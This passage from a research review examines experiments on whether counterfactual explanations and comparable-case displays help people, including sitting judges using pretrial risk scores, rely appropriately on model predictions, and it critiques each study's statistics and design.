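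Mothilal and colleagues also ran DiCE on a model they had trained on the COMPAS data with race as an input. The model predicted that a black woman over 45 with ten prior offences and a felony charge would reoffend. One of DiCE's four counterfactual examples changed only her race, to Caucasian. Another reduced her prior offences to nine and her charge to a misdemeanour. The example about race is useful to an auditor because it shows directly that the model's prediction can depend on race. It also gives a judge good reason to distrust the model, but it doesn't give the judge a better estimate of this woman's risk.

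Mothilal and colleagues did not test whether people learn from these examples, leaving that to later work. As a stand-in for a reader, they used a simple program that labels a new record according to whether it is closer to the original person or to one of the counterfactuals. With the income model, this program matched the original model's predictions near the cutoff better than LIME did. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, cite a 2023 count in which only 7% of papers proposing a way to generate counterfactuals included any evaluation with users.

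### Counterfactuals beside a re-arrest score

In 2023, Ibrahim and colleagues showed people DiCE's output in the experiment in which 559 Mechanical Turk workers each rated 30 COMPAS defendants. Two of the four explanation groups saw three altered profiles beside the model's score. Any of the model's six inputs could change in the diverse counterfactuals group, but only age, prior convictions and the degree of the charge could change in the selective counterfactuals group. The other two groups saw feature attributions, with one group shown the complete list and the other only the strongest input in each direction.

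None of the groups came close to a performance gain of 1, which would mean matching the model:

| Display | Prediction score | Performance gain |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Score with diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Score with selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Score with complete feature attribution | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Score with selective feature attribution | 0.75 | 0.47 |
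| Model alone | 0.80 | 1 |

All four explanation groups did significantly better than people without a score, but none did significantly better than people with the score alone. The counterfactual groups had the two lowest gains, but the differences are too small to establish that counterfactuals did harm. The gap in gain between 0.56 and 0.38 corresponds to less than 0.02 on the prediction score. The group with selective counterfactuals scored slightly below 0.75, which is what someone would get by answering 5 for every defendant.

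Participants were also asked how likely the person was to commit another crime before trial, but their answers were scored against a different outcome. The data that Ibrahim and colleagues published come from ProPublica's file of arrests over two years. Anyone who took the question literally would have given answers that were too low for that outcome. This affected every group, so it lowers the scores without favouring a particular display.

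The altered profiles may have been a poor test of the format. Ibrahim and colleagues describe them as randomly generated. They could not have used the search that Mothilal and colleagues describe, because it needs a model whose output changes smoothly, and theirs was a set of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. Ages in the examples could range from 18 to 96. One participant complained of "really high numbers of other convictions" and extreme differences in age, and began to ignore the examples. A careful search for the nearest plausible record might have worked better, so the result is stronger evidence against these examples than against counterfactuals in general.

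One participant found the counterfactual examples irrelevant because they showed how the algorithm could have decided differently, not why it had decided as it did. This complaint would apply even to well-chosen examples. On average, people rated the selective counterfactuals between slightly and moderately useful, and the other three explanations between moderately and very useful. Usefulness ratings had no significant relationship with accuracy in any group.

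### When the model was wrong

An explanation that doesn't change average accuracy could still be valuable if it helped people catch the model's errors. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by looking only at defendants whose outcomes the model had predicted wrongly. For these defendants, people shown diverse counterfactuals made significantly better predictions than people shown only the score (p < 0.05). No other explanation had a significant effect.

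This result can't bear much weight. Ibrahim and colleagues compared four explanations with the plain score, and even if none had any effect, four independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time. A common correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, and they report only that it was below 0.05. They also ran 25 tests of whether people in each of the five groups could judge their own performance and the model's, and whether they adjusted their reliance to match:

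| What people had to do | Groups that succeeded, of five |
|---|---|
| Judge their own accuracy | None |
| Judge the model's accuracy | Diverse counterfactuals |
| Rely more on the model when it was more accurate | All five |
| Judge the model's fairness | Complete feature attribution |
| Rely more on the model when it was fairer | None |

In the row where all five groups succeeded, people who saw only the score succeeded too, so that success can't be credited to explanations. Two of the other 20 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce one on average. One of the two was for diverse counterfactuals, which fits the idea that they helped people notice when the model was doing badly. But selective counterfactuals, which differed only in the features that could change, showed neither benefit.

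General distrust of the model could also explain better results on its errors, and more simply. Over all 30 defendants, people with diverse counterfactuals scored no higher than people with the plain score. If they did better where the model was wrong, they must have done worse where it was right, unless the statistical adjustments in the analysis of errors created the difference. General distrust produces this pattern because a participant who answers 6 instead of 8 for every high-scoring defendant will do better when there is no new arrest and worse when there is one, even if they can't tell which scores are wrong.

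Participants had little information for telling these cases apart, because they saw only the facts the model had used, plus race and gender. A score of 7 out of 10 also implies that about three in ten such people will not have a new arrest. Many of the model's "errors" were therefore people who had the less likely outcome, and explaining the formula could not have identified them in advance.

Some comments suggest how the altered profiles may have encouraged distrust. One participant felt that the algorithm was "off base" because it would have given a defendant a lower score for having more juvenile misdemeanours. This is a reasonable objection to the model as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the score for this defendant was too high or too low. Another participant usually lowered the estimate when a defendant was close to the age at which the algorithm's score would have fallen, though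 the plain score already shows how close a defendant is to the line between 5 and 6.

Ibrahim and colleagues write that their result indicates that some explanations "could legitimize or disguise" inaccurate and unfair predictions. This reading is puzzling, because people who saw diverse counterfactuals did better on the model's errors. The remark may refer to the three explanations that brought no improvement, but failing to reveal an error is different from hiding it. If an explanation disguised errors, people who saw it would do worse on those errors than people who saw only the plain score, and Ibrahim and colleagues report no such finding.

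### Therapists assessing stroke patients

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the effect of counterfactual explanations on trust*, asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to assess how well stroke patients moved. Participants watched a video of a patient raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink, and judged how close the patient came to completing the movement or whether the patient compensated, for example by leaning the trunk. They then saw a model's assessment, which they could check against the video, and could change their answer.

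Every participant used two versions of the screen. Both had a chart comparing the patient's two sides on the three features that mattered most to the model. One version added sentences describing how those features would have to change for the model to give a different assessment. Lee and Chew generated these with DiCE, asking for examples close to the patient and keeping the values within ranges taken from normal movement. This avoids the unrealistic examples that annoyed Ibrahim and colleagues' participants. Because both versions included the chart, the comparison can't show how counterfactuals would do by themselves.

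On each version, participants assessed eight cases, and the model was wrong in five of them. With the added counterfactuals, they made 29 more right decisions out of 136. Lee and Chew summarise this as a 21% reduction in over-reliance on wrong outputs, but 29 out of 136 is the change across all decisions, including those where the model was right. Their detailed counts separate the two:

| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Laypeople |
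|---|---|---|
| Additional rejections of wrong outputs | 11 of 35 (31%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Additional rejections of right outputs | 6 of 21 (29%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| Net increase in right decisions | 5 of 56 (9%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |

Counterfactuals increased therapists' rejection of right outputs almost as much as their rejection of wrong ones, and improved their decisions overall only because most of the outputs were wrong. If these rates stayed the same, therapists would make fewer right decisions with counterfactuals whenever the model was right more than about 52% of the time. Laypeople were more selective in what they rejected, and their threshold would be about 81%. Lee and Chew's model was much better than its record in the experiment suggests. In tests on patients who were not in its training data, it achieved F1 scores of 0.93 for movement completion and 0.79 for compensation,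 where F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

The counts may also overstate the effect, because they describe only final decisions. Lee and Chew also collected an answer before each participant saw the model's output. When the model was wrong, therapists' F1 scores dropped from their own first answers by 8.6 points with the feature chart and by 2.8 points when counterfactuals were added. Laypeople's scores dropped by 18.0 and 14.0 points, respectively. The drop was therefore smaller with counterfactuals by about 6 points for therapists and 4 for laypeople. F1 isn't the same as the share of right decisions, but the contrast with 31% and 56% is so large that some of the difference in the counts was probably there before anyone saw an explanation.

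Participants rated their trust in the model at 74 out of 100 with the feature chart and 45 with the added counterfactuals. Lee and Chew regard 45 as better calibrated, since the model was right in 37.5% of the cases. But participants found the version with counterfactuals less useful and more frustrating, and some thought the text was confusing or took more effort. They may have trusted the model less because they disliked the screen. If so, they would have trusted a model that was nearly always right just as little.

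Each decision took 75 seconds on average with the counterfactuals and 57 seconds without them. Lee and Chew had hoped the counterfactuals would make people read more slowly and deliberately, but any additional paragraph would probably have taken time to read. The experiment had only 17 participants and one exercise, and it compared a chart with text, so the results need testing in a larger experiment with a tool that is usually right.

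### Ranges instead of single values

Röber and colleagues changed the form of the counterfactual. A point counterfactual gives one altered value, such as "if the living area were 92 square metres, the predicted price would be €50,000 lower". An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as "if the living area were between 85 and 99 square metres". A range describes more of the model's behaviour because it shows that the exact figure doesn't matter.

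They tested both forms in early 2025 with 236 Mechanical Turk workers, who estimated house prices in the Netherlands. The stakes were low, since a bad estimate only slightly reduced a participant's chance of winning a £50 gift card. Each person saw one of four displays throughout: the model's price alone, or the price with feature importance scores, a point counterfactual, or an interval counterfactual.

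In the first 20 rounds, participants saw a house's features, the model's price and any explanation, and estimated the true price. People with intervals estimated it significantly more accurately than people with no explanation (standardised coefficient −0.164, p < 0.05, where a negative number means a smaller error). For point counterfactuals, the coefficient was −0.123 (p = 0.079). Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of explanation, although they claim in their abstract that the results clearly show intervals are superior to the other types. The data support only the claim that intervals are better than no explanation, and they may or may not be better than point counterfactuals.

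Röber and colleagues treat this smaller error as a sign that people understood the model better. But in the next 20 rounds, when participants had to guess the model's price from the features alone, no group did significantly better than another. People with intervals may have stayed closer to the model's price in the first rounds, which would also have reduced their errors if the model was more accurate than they were.

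In the last 30 rounds, which measured delegation, participants saw the features of a house and chose whether to estimate its price themselves or leave the estimate to the model. People who had worked with interval counterfactuals chose the model significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations (p < 0.01). People who had worked with point counterfactuals or feature importance scores did not. In half of these rounds, Röber and colleagues hid three of the ten features, and the interval group's higher rate of delegation disappeared. All groups, including the one without explanations, left most of these estimates to the model. People seem to delegate readily when they know they are missing information.

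More delegation was probably sensible in this task, since participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But a general increase in reliance does not show whether people knew when to reject a prediction. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they would have had to vary the model's accuracy to find out whether the additional trust was justified. Interval counterfactuals increased reliance on the model, while the counterfactuals in Lee and Chew's experiment reduced it, and neither experiment shows that experts became better at telling good outputs from bad ones.

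The Public Safety Assessment would be easy to explain with ranges because its formula already uses bands. In Cole's case, the judge's screen could show "at any age below 23, the recommendation would have been Level 4" instead of naming the age of 22. This would give the judge the actual rule and avoid implying that 22 is special. It might also make the recommendation look more authoritative, which could lead the judge to accept Level 3 more readily without learning anything new about Cole.

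## Why did sitting judges set counterfactual explanations aside?

Yacoby and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations with eight sitting judges in American state courts, all of whom made release decisions and already used the PSA. At first, the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones, and some revised their decisions. Once they understood the counterfactuals, they ignored them. This appears to be the only published study of judges using counterfactual explanations.

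### How the sessions worked

The researchers built written cases from Iowa court records. For each case, a judge made a first decision, saw counterfactuals that each changed a single fact, and could then revise the decision. In these think-aloud trials, the judges said what they were thinking as they worked.

The display presented the counterfactuals as "additional information", each in the form "if… changes from Yes → No". In this form, Martin Cole's screen would show that if his pending charge changes from Yes → No, the recommendation changes from Level 3 to Level 2.

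Four judges took part in the first round and four in the second. Judges in the first round had misread the counterfactuals, so the researchers added live training to the second. Without it, they could not have known whether a judge who ignored a counterfactual found it useless or had not understood it. But a trainer who stresses that the changes in a counterfactual never happened may also give judges the impression that those changes don't matter.

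### Mistaking a hypothetical change for a real one

A judge who misreads a counterfactual believes that someone has corrected or updated the defendant's record. Two of Cole's counterfactuals show what this would mean:

| Change shown to the judge | What it means | What a judge might take it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pending charge, Yes → No: Level 2 | A person with Cole's record but no pending charge would get Level 2 | The prosecutor has dropped Cole's earlier charge |
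| Age, 27 → 22: Level 4 | A person with Cole's record who was 22 would get Level 4 | Court staff had his age wrong, and he is 22 |

Revising the decision is a sensible response to the mistaken reading, because if the earlier charge were really gone, there would be less reason to make Cole check in every month. The judges who revised their decisions thought they had learned something new about the defendant, so their revisions don't show that an explanation persuaded them. Yacoby and colleagues' statement in their abstract that the counterfactuals did not alter the judges' decisions can only apply to judges who had understood them.

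The researchers could catch the mistake because the judges were talking. In most online experiments with laypeople, participants only enter an answer. If someone in Ibrahim and colleagues' study had believed that a defendant really had fewer convictions, the data would have contained only a lower estimate. Nobody knows how many lay participants made this mistake.

The wording of the explanations probably contributed. "Changes" is in the present tense, an arrow from Yes to No looks like a correction to a form, and in a courtroom "additional information" usually means new facts about the case. A sentence such as "with no pending charge, the recommendation would have been Level 2" is harder to misread.

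Interviews in *Beyond Correlation* (2024) suggest that lawyers aren't the only professionals who struggle with counterfactuals. Researchers asked six data visualisation experts about charts that compare a selected part of a dataset with a counterfactual part. Four had no prior knowledge of counterfactuals and found the definitions hard even with examples. However, those charts are very different from a line about a pending charge.

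### The due process risk

Yacoby and colleagues warn that the misreading could threaten a defendant's right to due process. A judge who acts on a hypothetical change decides the defendant's case on facts that aren't true of that person.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Townsend v. Burke* (1948) gives this warning some support. Townsend pleaded guilty to burglary and robbery in Pennsylvania without a lawyer. Before sentencing him to ten to twenty years in prison, the judge read out a list of earlier charges. Townsend had been found not guilty of two of them, and a magistrate had dismissed a third. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the sentence rested on "assumptions concerning his criminal record which were materially untrue". The Court held that it did not matter whether the errors were careless or deliberate.

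The case doesn't settle what would happen if a judge misread a counterfactual at a bail hearing. It concerned sentencing, and the Court placed great weight on Townsend's lack of a lawyer to correct the record. The Court also wrote that "mere error" on a question of fact would not necessarily violate due process. One misread line about Cole's age might not amount to the "extensively and materially false" foundation the Court described.

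In another respect, a misread screen could be worse. Townsend's judge recited the charges aloud, so a higher court could find his errors in the transcript. A judge who silently misreads a screen may leave no trace of the error, so even a good defence lawyer wouldn't know to correct it.

It also matters whether a counterfactual raises or lowers the recommendation. Cole might have to accept stricter supervision if a judge wrongly believed that he was 22, but he would benefit, and have nothing to appeal, if the judge wrongly believed that his pending charge had disappeared. A court worried only about the defendant's rights could remove the counterfactuals that raise the recommendation, but judges would then see only reasons for leniency.

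### What the judges did once they understood

After the misunderstanding was cleared up, the judges said their role is to decide about the actual defendant. Yacoby and colleagues took their title from this objection: "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?"

The objection is sound when the recorded facts are right, but weaker when one of them is in doubt. Suppose Cole's lawyer says that the pending charge rests on a mistaken identification and will soon be dropped. The PSA counts the charge in full, however weak it is. If the lawyer is right, the judge needs to know what the recommendation would be without the charge, and the counterfactual shows that it would be Level 2.

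One judge, P4, came close to this use. P4 might use the facts that a recommendation was sensitive to when deciding what to ask at a hearing. In Cole's case, that would mean asking about the pending charge, the jail sentence and the missed court date, since removing any one of them lowers the recommendation to Level 2.

P4 also said that a large jump in the recommendation after one small change would be a reason to question the tool. This check makes sense for a complicated model, but it can raise false alarms with a tool that sorts people into bands. For example, a defendant with seven points toward new arrest and one with eight both score a 5, but losing one point lowers the score only for the defendant with seven, who is at the edge of the band. None of the changes worked out for Cole moves him by more than one level, so P4 would probably find nothing wrong using this check.

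### Legal counterfactuals and model counterfactuals

Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training helps explain why the judges weren't interested in counterfactual explanations. Lawyers learn to ask what a party could have done differently, such as whether a driver could have braked in time, whereas these explanations concern the model's behaviour.

The contrast is real, but it leaves out an important part of the law, which also uses counterfactuals about decision-makers. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), on employees fired for being gay or transgender, the U.S. Supreme Court held that to find out whether an employer fired someone because of sex, a court must "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The court imagines the employee's sex to be different and asks whether the employer would have made the same decision, not what the employee could have done differently.

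A sex discrimination claim has the same form as the search for a counterfactual explanation. If f is the employer instead of a model, x is the employee, and x′ is the same employee with a different sex, the employer is liable when f(x′) ≠ f(x). Judges in these cases therefore have to reason about how a decision-maker would respond to altered facts, although a judge who spends most days on bail hearings may rarely have to do so.

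Judges may have set counterfactual explanations aside because the court at a bail hearing is deciding what to do with the defendant, not judging the PSA. In a discrimination case, the court is judging the employer's conduct, so a counterfactual about the employer answers the question before it. If this is right, the same judges should take counterfactuals seriously when a defence lawyer challenges the tool itself, for example by arguing that it treats young people too harshly. Nobody has tested that prediction.

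*Bostock* also helps to explain a subtler mistake that listeners may make, which is to assume that any cause someone mentions is the main one. As the Court points out, people in conversation tend to name only the main cause. But an event can have several but-for causes, meaning causes without which it would not have happened. The Court gives the example of a car accident that happened because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal. Cole's pending charge, jail sentence and missed court date are likewise each a but-for cause of Level 3.

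Seven participants in the *Explanation Navigator* study (2026) made a similar assumption. They treated the features in the smallest counterfactual change as the most important ones for the original prediction, which a counterfactual doesn't establish. For example, removing Cole's jail sentence has the same effect on his recommendation as removing his pending charge, although the charge adds more points toward new arrest. Teaching judges that the change is hypothetical would not by itself prevent this error.

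### Other reasons the judges may have ignored them

Poor wording can explain the misreading, but it doesn't easily explain why judges ignored the counterfactuals after they understood them. Several other features of the study might explain this.

The judges had already made a decision when they saw the counterfactuals, but reluctance to reverse it does not alone explain why they set the counterfactuals aside. Some judges did revise their decisions while they believed that the changes were real, and Fogliato and colleagues' lay participants also moved toward a model's estimate after committing to an answer of their own. The earlier decision may still have mattered, because a new fact gives a judge a respectable reason to change course, while changing course over a fact about the formula may feel like admitting that the first decision was careless.

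The cases were also on paper, so the judges had nobody to question and couldn't try P4's idea of using counterfactuals to choose questions. The study may therefore have missed the most practical use that any participant described. In a real hearing, lawyers might also point to the same counterfactual and argue about it.

The choice of tool may also have mattered. These judges knew the PSA from their own work and may have already known that a pending charge raises the score. If so, they learned little from the counterfactual. The same kind of explanation would be more informative for a model whose scoring rules can't be read from a table.

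Finally, the judges gave various reasons for following or ignoring the PSA's recommendation when no counterfactual was involved. A judge who ignores a recommendation because of a factor the formula leaves out has little reason to care what would have changed the recommendation.

### What eight judges can and cannot show

A study of eight people can reveal a common problem. If one judge in five were prone to a particular misreading, a random group of eight would include at least one such judge about 83% of the time. The study gives good reason to test any counterfactual display on a few judges before a court installs it.

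Eight judges are too few to estimate how common a reaction is. Even if they were a random sample and none had used a counterfactual after understanding it, the true share of judges who would use one could be as high as 31% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). A reaction seen in one of the eight, like P4's, could be shared by anywhere from under 1% to about 53% of judges. The sample was also not random, since all eight already used the PSA and agreed to take part in a study about it.

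The design also can't show whether the counterfactuals would have improved decisions. Testing that would require cases in which the recommendation was clearly wrong, for example because a clerk had entered a false answer, and checking whether counterfactuals helped judges notice. Yacoby and colleagues report no result for the race-matched pairs of cases described in the appendix, and there were too few judges for a comparison to mean much.

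### What a larger study would have to vary

The competing explanations make different predictions, so a larger experiment could separate them:

| What to vary | Comparison | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Changes from Yes → No" or "would have been" | Whether the display caused the misreading |
| Timing | Counterfactuals before or after the first decision | Whether judges were defending a decision already made |
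| Setting | Written case or mock hearing with lawyers | Whether counterfactuals lead to better questions |
| Facts | All undisputed or one in doubt | Whether judges use counterfactuals when an input may be wrong |
| Tool | PSA or a model without a public points table | Whether the judges already knew what the counterfactuals told them |
| Task | Deciding on release or hearing a challenge to the tool | Whether relevance to the legal question matters |

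One group should also decide a second time without seeing a counterfactual, because some judges may change their minds simply from looking at the case again.

Three further factors come from research outside the courts. The first is the direction of the counterfactual, or whether it describes a better or a worse outcome, which *For Better or Worse* (2023) examines. The second is format, such as the ranges that Röber and colleagues tested. The third is the defendant's race. In *When Bias Backfires* (2025), Kuhl and Bush found that adding counterfactual explanations to biased recommendations in a simulated hiring task reversed the bias that people took on from them.

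No such study of judges seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest recent experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), had 48 people from the online platform Prolific make parole decisions without help, with a recommendation, and with a recommendation plus an explanation based on a definition of fairness. It did not use judges or the kind of counterfactual that Yacoby and colleagues tested.

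Recruiting enough judges for an experiment would be difficult but possible. Suppose judges revise 5% of their decisions when they only take a second look and 15% when they also see a counterfactual. The experiment would need about 137 independent decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. But decisions by the same judge tend to be similar. If each judge decided ten cases and the correlation between one judge's decisions were 0.1, each group would need about 260 decisions, or roughly 26 judges. Comparing two wordings of the counterfactual with no counterfactual would take three groups, or nearly 80 judges, about ten times as many as Yacoby and colleagues had.

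## Does showing comparable cases improve reliance or only increase agreement?

The judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study disregarded counterfactual explanations because the changes they described had never happened. Comparable cases avoid this problem because they describe real defendants, but experiments on their effect have produced conflicting results. In one, people who saw comparable cases resisted a model's wrong predictions better than people who saw feature attributions. In another, people whose screens included comparable cases gave up more of their own correct answers. The two experiments showed different information about each past case, which probably explains much of the conflict.

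### How software chooses the neighbours

Software that looks for comparable cases turns each record into a list of numbers, measures how far every past record is from the present one, and shows the closest few. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used Euclidean distance, which for two records x and z is:

distance = √[(x₁ − z₁)² + (x₂ − z₂)² + …]

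In one of their tasks, participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The records contained categories, such as occupation, and numbers, such as age. To compare categories, the program gives each occupation its own column, with a 1 for the person's occupation and a 0 for all others. Two people who differ only in occupation therefore differ in two columns and are √2, or about 1.4, apart. If the columns are not rescaled first, a nurse aged 40 is closer to a lawyer aged 40 than to a nurse aged 42.

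The choice of distance measure matters here, as it does for counterfactuals, and can reverse the conclusion that the comparison cases suggest. Suppose a county has records of six released defendants who match Martin Cole on everything except the facts in this invented table. Cole is 27, has a pending charge, and missed one court date in the past two years.

| Past defendant | Age | Pending charge | Missed court dates | Distance in plain units | PSA answers that differ | Outcome |
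|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | No | 0 | 3 | 2 | No new arrest |
| B | 26 | No | 1 | 2 | 1 | No new arrest |
| C | 27 | No | 0 | 2 | 2 | New arrest |
| D | 34 | Yes | 1 | 7 | 0 | New arrest |
| E | 38 | Yes | 1 | 11 | 0 | New arrest |
| F | 45 | Yes | 1 | 18 | 0 | No new arrest |

In plain units, each year of age and every other difference again counts as 1, so Cole's three nearest neighbours are A, B and C, two of whom had no new arrest. The other measure counts how many of the PSA's nine questions have different answers for the two people being compared. The PSA treats everyone aged 23 or older alike, so the nearest three are D, E and F, two of whom had a new arrest. The choice of measure would therefore determine whether the cases on a judge's screen looked reassuring or worrying, and the screen would not show which measure was used.

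A real county might have hundreds of past defendants with the same nine answers as Cole. The software would then need another rule to choose among them, such as picking the most recent, and that rule could also change which outcomes appear on the screen.

Images need a different method, because two photographs of the same bird can have very different pixels. Casolin and colleagues used a program called ExMatchina, which compares the numbers that a neural network computes from each image in its last convolutional layer, shortly before it reaches an answer. If a and b are the two lists of numbers, their cosine similarity is:

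similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The neighbours are therefore images that the network treats as alike. If the network confuses two species, it probably computes similar numbers for both, so the neighbours of a misidentified bird may well belong to the wrong species. They will also tend to look like the misidentified bird, because that resemblance caused the error.

### Outcomes, predictions and past decisions

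Five past outcomes, like three, are weak evidence about a defendant's risk. If three of Cole's five nearest neighbours had a new arrest, a judge might conclude that his risk is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. If the true rate were 15%, three or more of the five would have a new arrest about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 95%, three or fewer would about as often. With 60 arrests among 100 neighbours, the interval would narrow to between 50% and 70%, but in most datasets the hundredth-nearest person is not much like the defendant.

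The data researchers used to build the score may also include the five neighbours. If so, a judge who adjusts the score for them would be counting them twice. Even if the five were new, they should hardly change the estimate. Tuolumne County's figures imply that Cole has a 45% chance of a new arrest. Suppose that figure came from 500 similar people, 225 of whom had a new arrest. Adding five more people, three of them with a new arrest, would raise the rate from 45.0% to 45.1%.

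Outcomes are also known only for defendants whom judges released. If judges jailed the defendants who seemed most dangerous because of facts missing from the record, the remaining comparable cases will make people like Cole look safer than they are.

Similar records usually get similar scores, so the model's predictions for the neighbours will mostly agree with its prediction for the present case. Showing three neighbours with a score of 5 adds nothing to Cole's own 5. Showing their real outcomes as well makes them informative, because the reader can then see whether the tool was right about people like Cole.

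The third possibility is to show what earlier judges decided. A judge who sees that three similar defendants all got monthly check-ins learns about local practice and might treat like cases alike. But those decisions are not evidence of how the defendants behaved, and if local judges have been too harsh or too lenient, the display would help continue that pattern. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Casolin and colleagues included past decisions in their displays.

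### Neighbours beside a re-arrest prediction

The largest of these experiments, *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021), also used the task closest to a court's. Wang and Yin asked 782 people whether defendants would reoffend within two years and 561 people whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area of forest. They chose these tasks because people know more about one than the other. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending.

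Each participant made 32 predictions. For each one, they gave a first answer, saw the model's prediction and gave a final answer. The model was confident in some of its predictions and unsure about others. There were five conditions:

- The control group saw the prediction alone.
- One group also saw feature importance, which ranks the inputs by how much they matter to the model.
- Another saw feature contribution, which is a form of feature attribution.
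- Another saw nearest neighbours.
- The last group saw counterfactual explanations.

Wang and Yin judged each display by whether it helped people understand the model better, notice when it was uncertain, and calibrate their trust, which means trusting its right predictions and not its wrong ones. They measured understanding with factual questions at the end and with people's own ratings.

On the forest task, many of the explanations met none of the three standards. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that on the re-arrest task, feature contribution met more of them than the other explanations, while counterfactual explanations did not seem to improve calibrated trust. Wang and Yin extended the work in 2022 in *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, with three experiments using a simpler and a more complex model. Feature contribution again did best on the familiar task,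 even with the complex model.

Casolin and colleagues summarise the results as showing that feature-based explanations helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, while example-based explanations did not. This is direct evidence against the idea that comparable cases help laypeople use a re-arrest prediction, but it applies only to cases chosen as nearest neighbours.

As Chen and colleagues describe it, Wang and Yin always showed one past case with the same prediction as the present case and one with the opposite prediction, and they used only cases that the model had predicted correctly. Participants therefore never saw the model make a mistake on a similar case. With this design, Cole's screen would show one neighbour with a new arrest and one without, as would the screen of a defendant with a 5% or a 95% risk, so participants could learn nothing from counting outcomes.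 They could only judge which neighbour was more like the defendant, and one of the two might not be very similar, because the program had to find a case with the opposite prediction.

The success of feature contribution is harder to reconcile with other results. Green and Chen's feature lists did not significantly improve risk estimates in 2019, and neither did Ibrahim and colleagues' in 2023. Those experiments scored participants' probability estimates, while Wang and Yin asked for yes-or-no answers and measured trust in correct and incorrect predictions separately. The different measures could explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

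### When people can see the model's mistakes

Chen and colleagues showed two neighbours without filtering out cases the model got wrong, and gave the real outcome and the model's prediction for each. They recruited 26 people through Twitter and a large technology company's message boards. Half predicted incomes from census records. The other half read online biographies and guessed whether the person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

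After five practice cases with feedback, participants judged 16 cases without help. They then judged the same 16 in a new order with the model's prediction, while thinking aloud. Eight predictions came with feature attributions from LIME and the other eight with comparable cases. The model was right about ten of the 16. Its normal accuracy was higher, at 80.8% for incomes and 75.4% for professions, but Chen and colleagues included extra errors to study over-reliance.

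With comparable cases, participants were right 71% of the time on both tasks, compared with 62.5% for the model and about 60% for unaided participants. With feature attributions, they were right 61% of the time for incomes and 64% for professions. The detailed counts, added up across the two tasks, show where the difference arose:

| | Decisions per display | Right answers with feature attributions | Right answers with comparable cases |
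|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 130 | 114 (95 when unaided) | 114 (88 when unaided) |
| Model wrong | 78 | 16 (31 when unaided) | 34 (38 when unaided) |
| All | 208 | 130 (126 when unaided) | 148 (126 when unaided) |

Participants did equally well with comparable cases and feature attributions when the model was right. When it was wrong, they gave 18 more right answers with comparable cases. Seven of the 18 came from the answers they gave before seeing any prediction, which were right 38 times with comparable cases and 31 times with feature attributions. Another four came from abandoning fewer of these correct answers, 14 of 38 with comparable cases compared with 18 of 31 with feature attributions. The last seven came from correcting wrong answers, which participants did ten times with comparable cases and three times with feature attributions.

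The benefit was concentrated in cases where the screen showed the model making two mistakes. The next table divides the decisions made with comparable cases by how well the model had done on the two neighbours:

| Model's predictions for the two neighbours | Right answers when the model was wrong | Right answers when the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9 of 33 (27%) | 87 of 93 (94%) |
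| One right | 5 of 22 (23%) | 27 of 37 (73%) |
| Both wrong | 20 of 23 (87%) | Never occurred |

In this experiment, two wrong predictions appeared among the comparable cases only when the model was also wrong about the present case. Participants noticed them and usually got the answer right. A single wrong prediction was uninformative, since it appeared in 28% of the decisions where the model was wrong and 28% of those where it was right. In decisions without two visible mistakes, participants with comparable cases were only slightly better at rejecting wrong predictions than participants with feature attributions.

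Some participants may have concluded from the model's two mistakes that it was unreliable for people like this one. Others may have ignored the model and copied the neighbours' outcomes, which usually contradict the model's present answer when it was wrong about both neighbours. One participant said they trusted the real outcomes more than the model's predictions. Copying the nearest neighbour every time would have been only 63% accurate for incomes and 60% for professions, so participants who reached 71% must have been more selective.

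### Three ways to reject a prediction

Chen and colleagues identified three kinds of intuition in the recordings that led people to override the model, and used them to explain why the two displays produced different results.

One is a strong view of the answer itself, as when a participant who knew something about truck drivers' pay ignored the model's prediction for a truck driver. Feature attributions seemed to interfere with such views. In the biography task they appeared as coloured highlights on the text, and one participant complained that the highlights made them "think less". Comparable cases were shown separately from the record, so people could read about the person first.

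Participants also used their knowledge of particular features. When shown feature attributions, they often disputed the weight given to a feature, such as age. This sometimes led them to abandon a right answer that the model shared, which happened in six cases. It never happened with comparable cases, where participants instead asked whether the case was really similar and what the differences implied. One participant changed their answer from "psychologist" to "teacher" after noticing that the biography in a comparable case mentioned the same organisation.

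The third kind of intuition is about the model's limits, and the two visible mistakes mattered most for it. Feature attributions can also suggest that a prediction is uncertain, when the reasons for and against it nearly balance, but few participants noticed this.

Chen and colleagues predict that comparable cases will be most useful to people who know little about the subject, because spotting a model's mistakes takes no expertise. They report that the five participants with the lowest unaided accuracy improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with comparable cases. This is weak support for the prediction, because people selected for a bad first result tend to do better the next time anyway, and 52.5% is only 21 correct decisions out of 40.

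Participants did not reliably prefer the display that helped them more. Eleven preferred feature attributions, ten preferred comparable cases, and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred feature attributions had done better with comparable cases. A court that chose a display based on its judges' preferences could easily pick the less helpful one.

### How far the result can go

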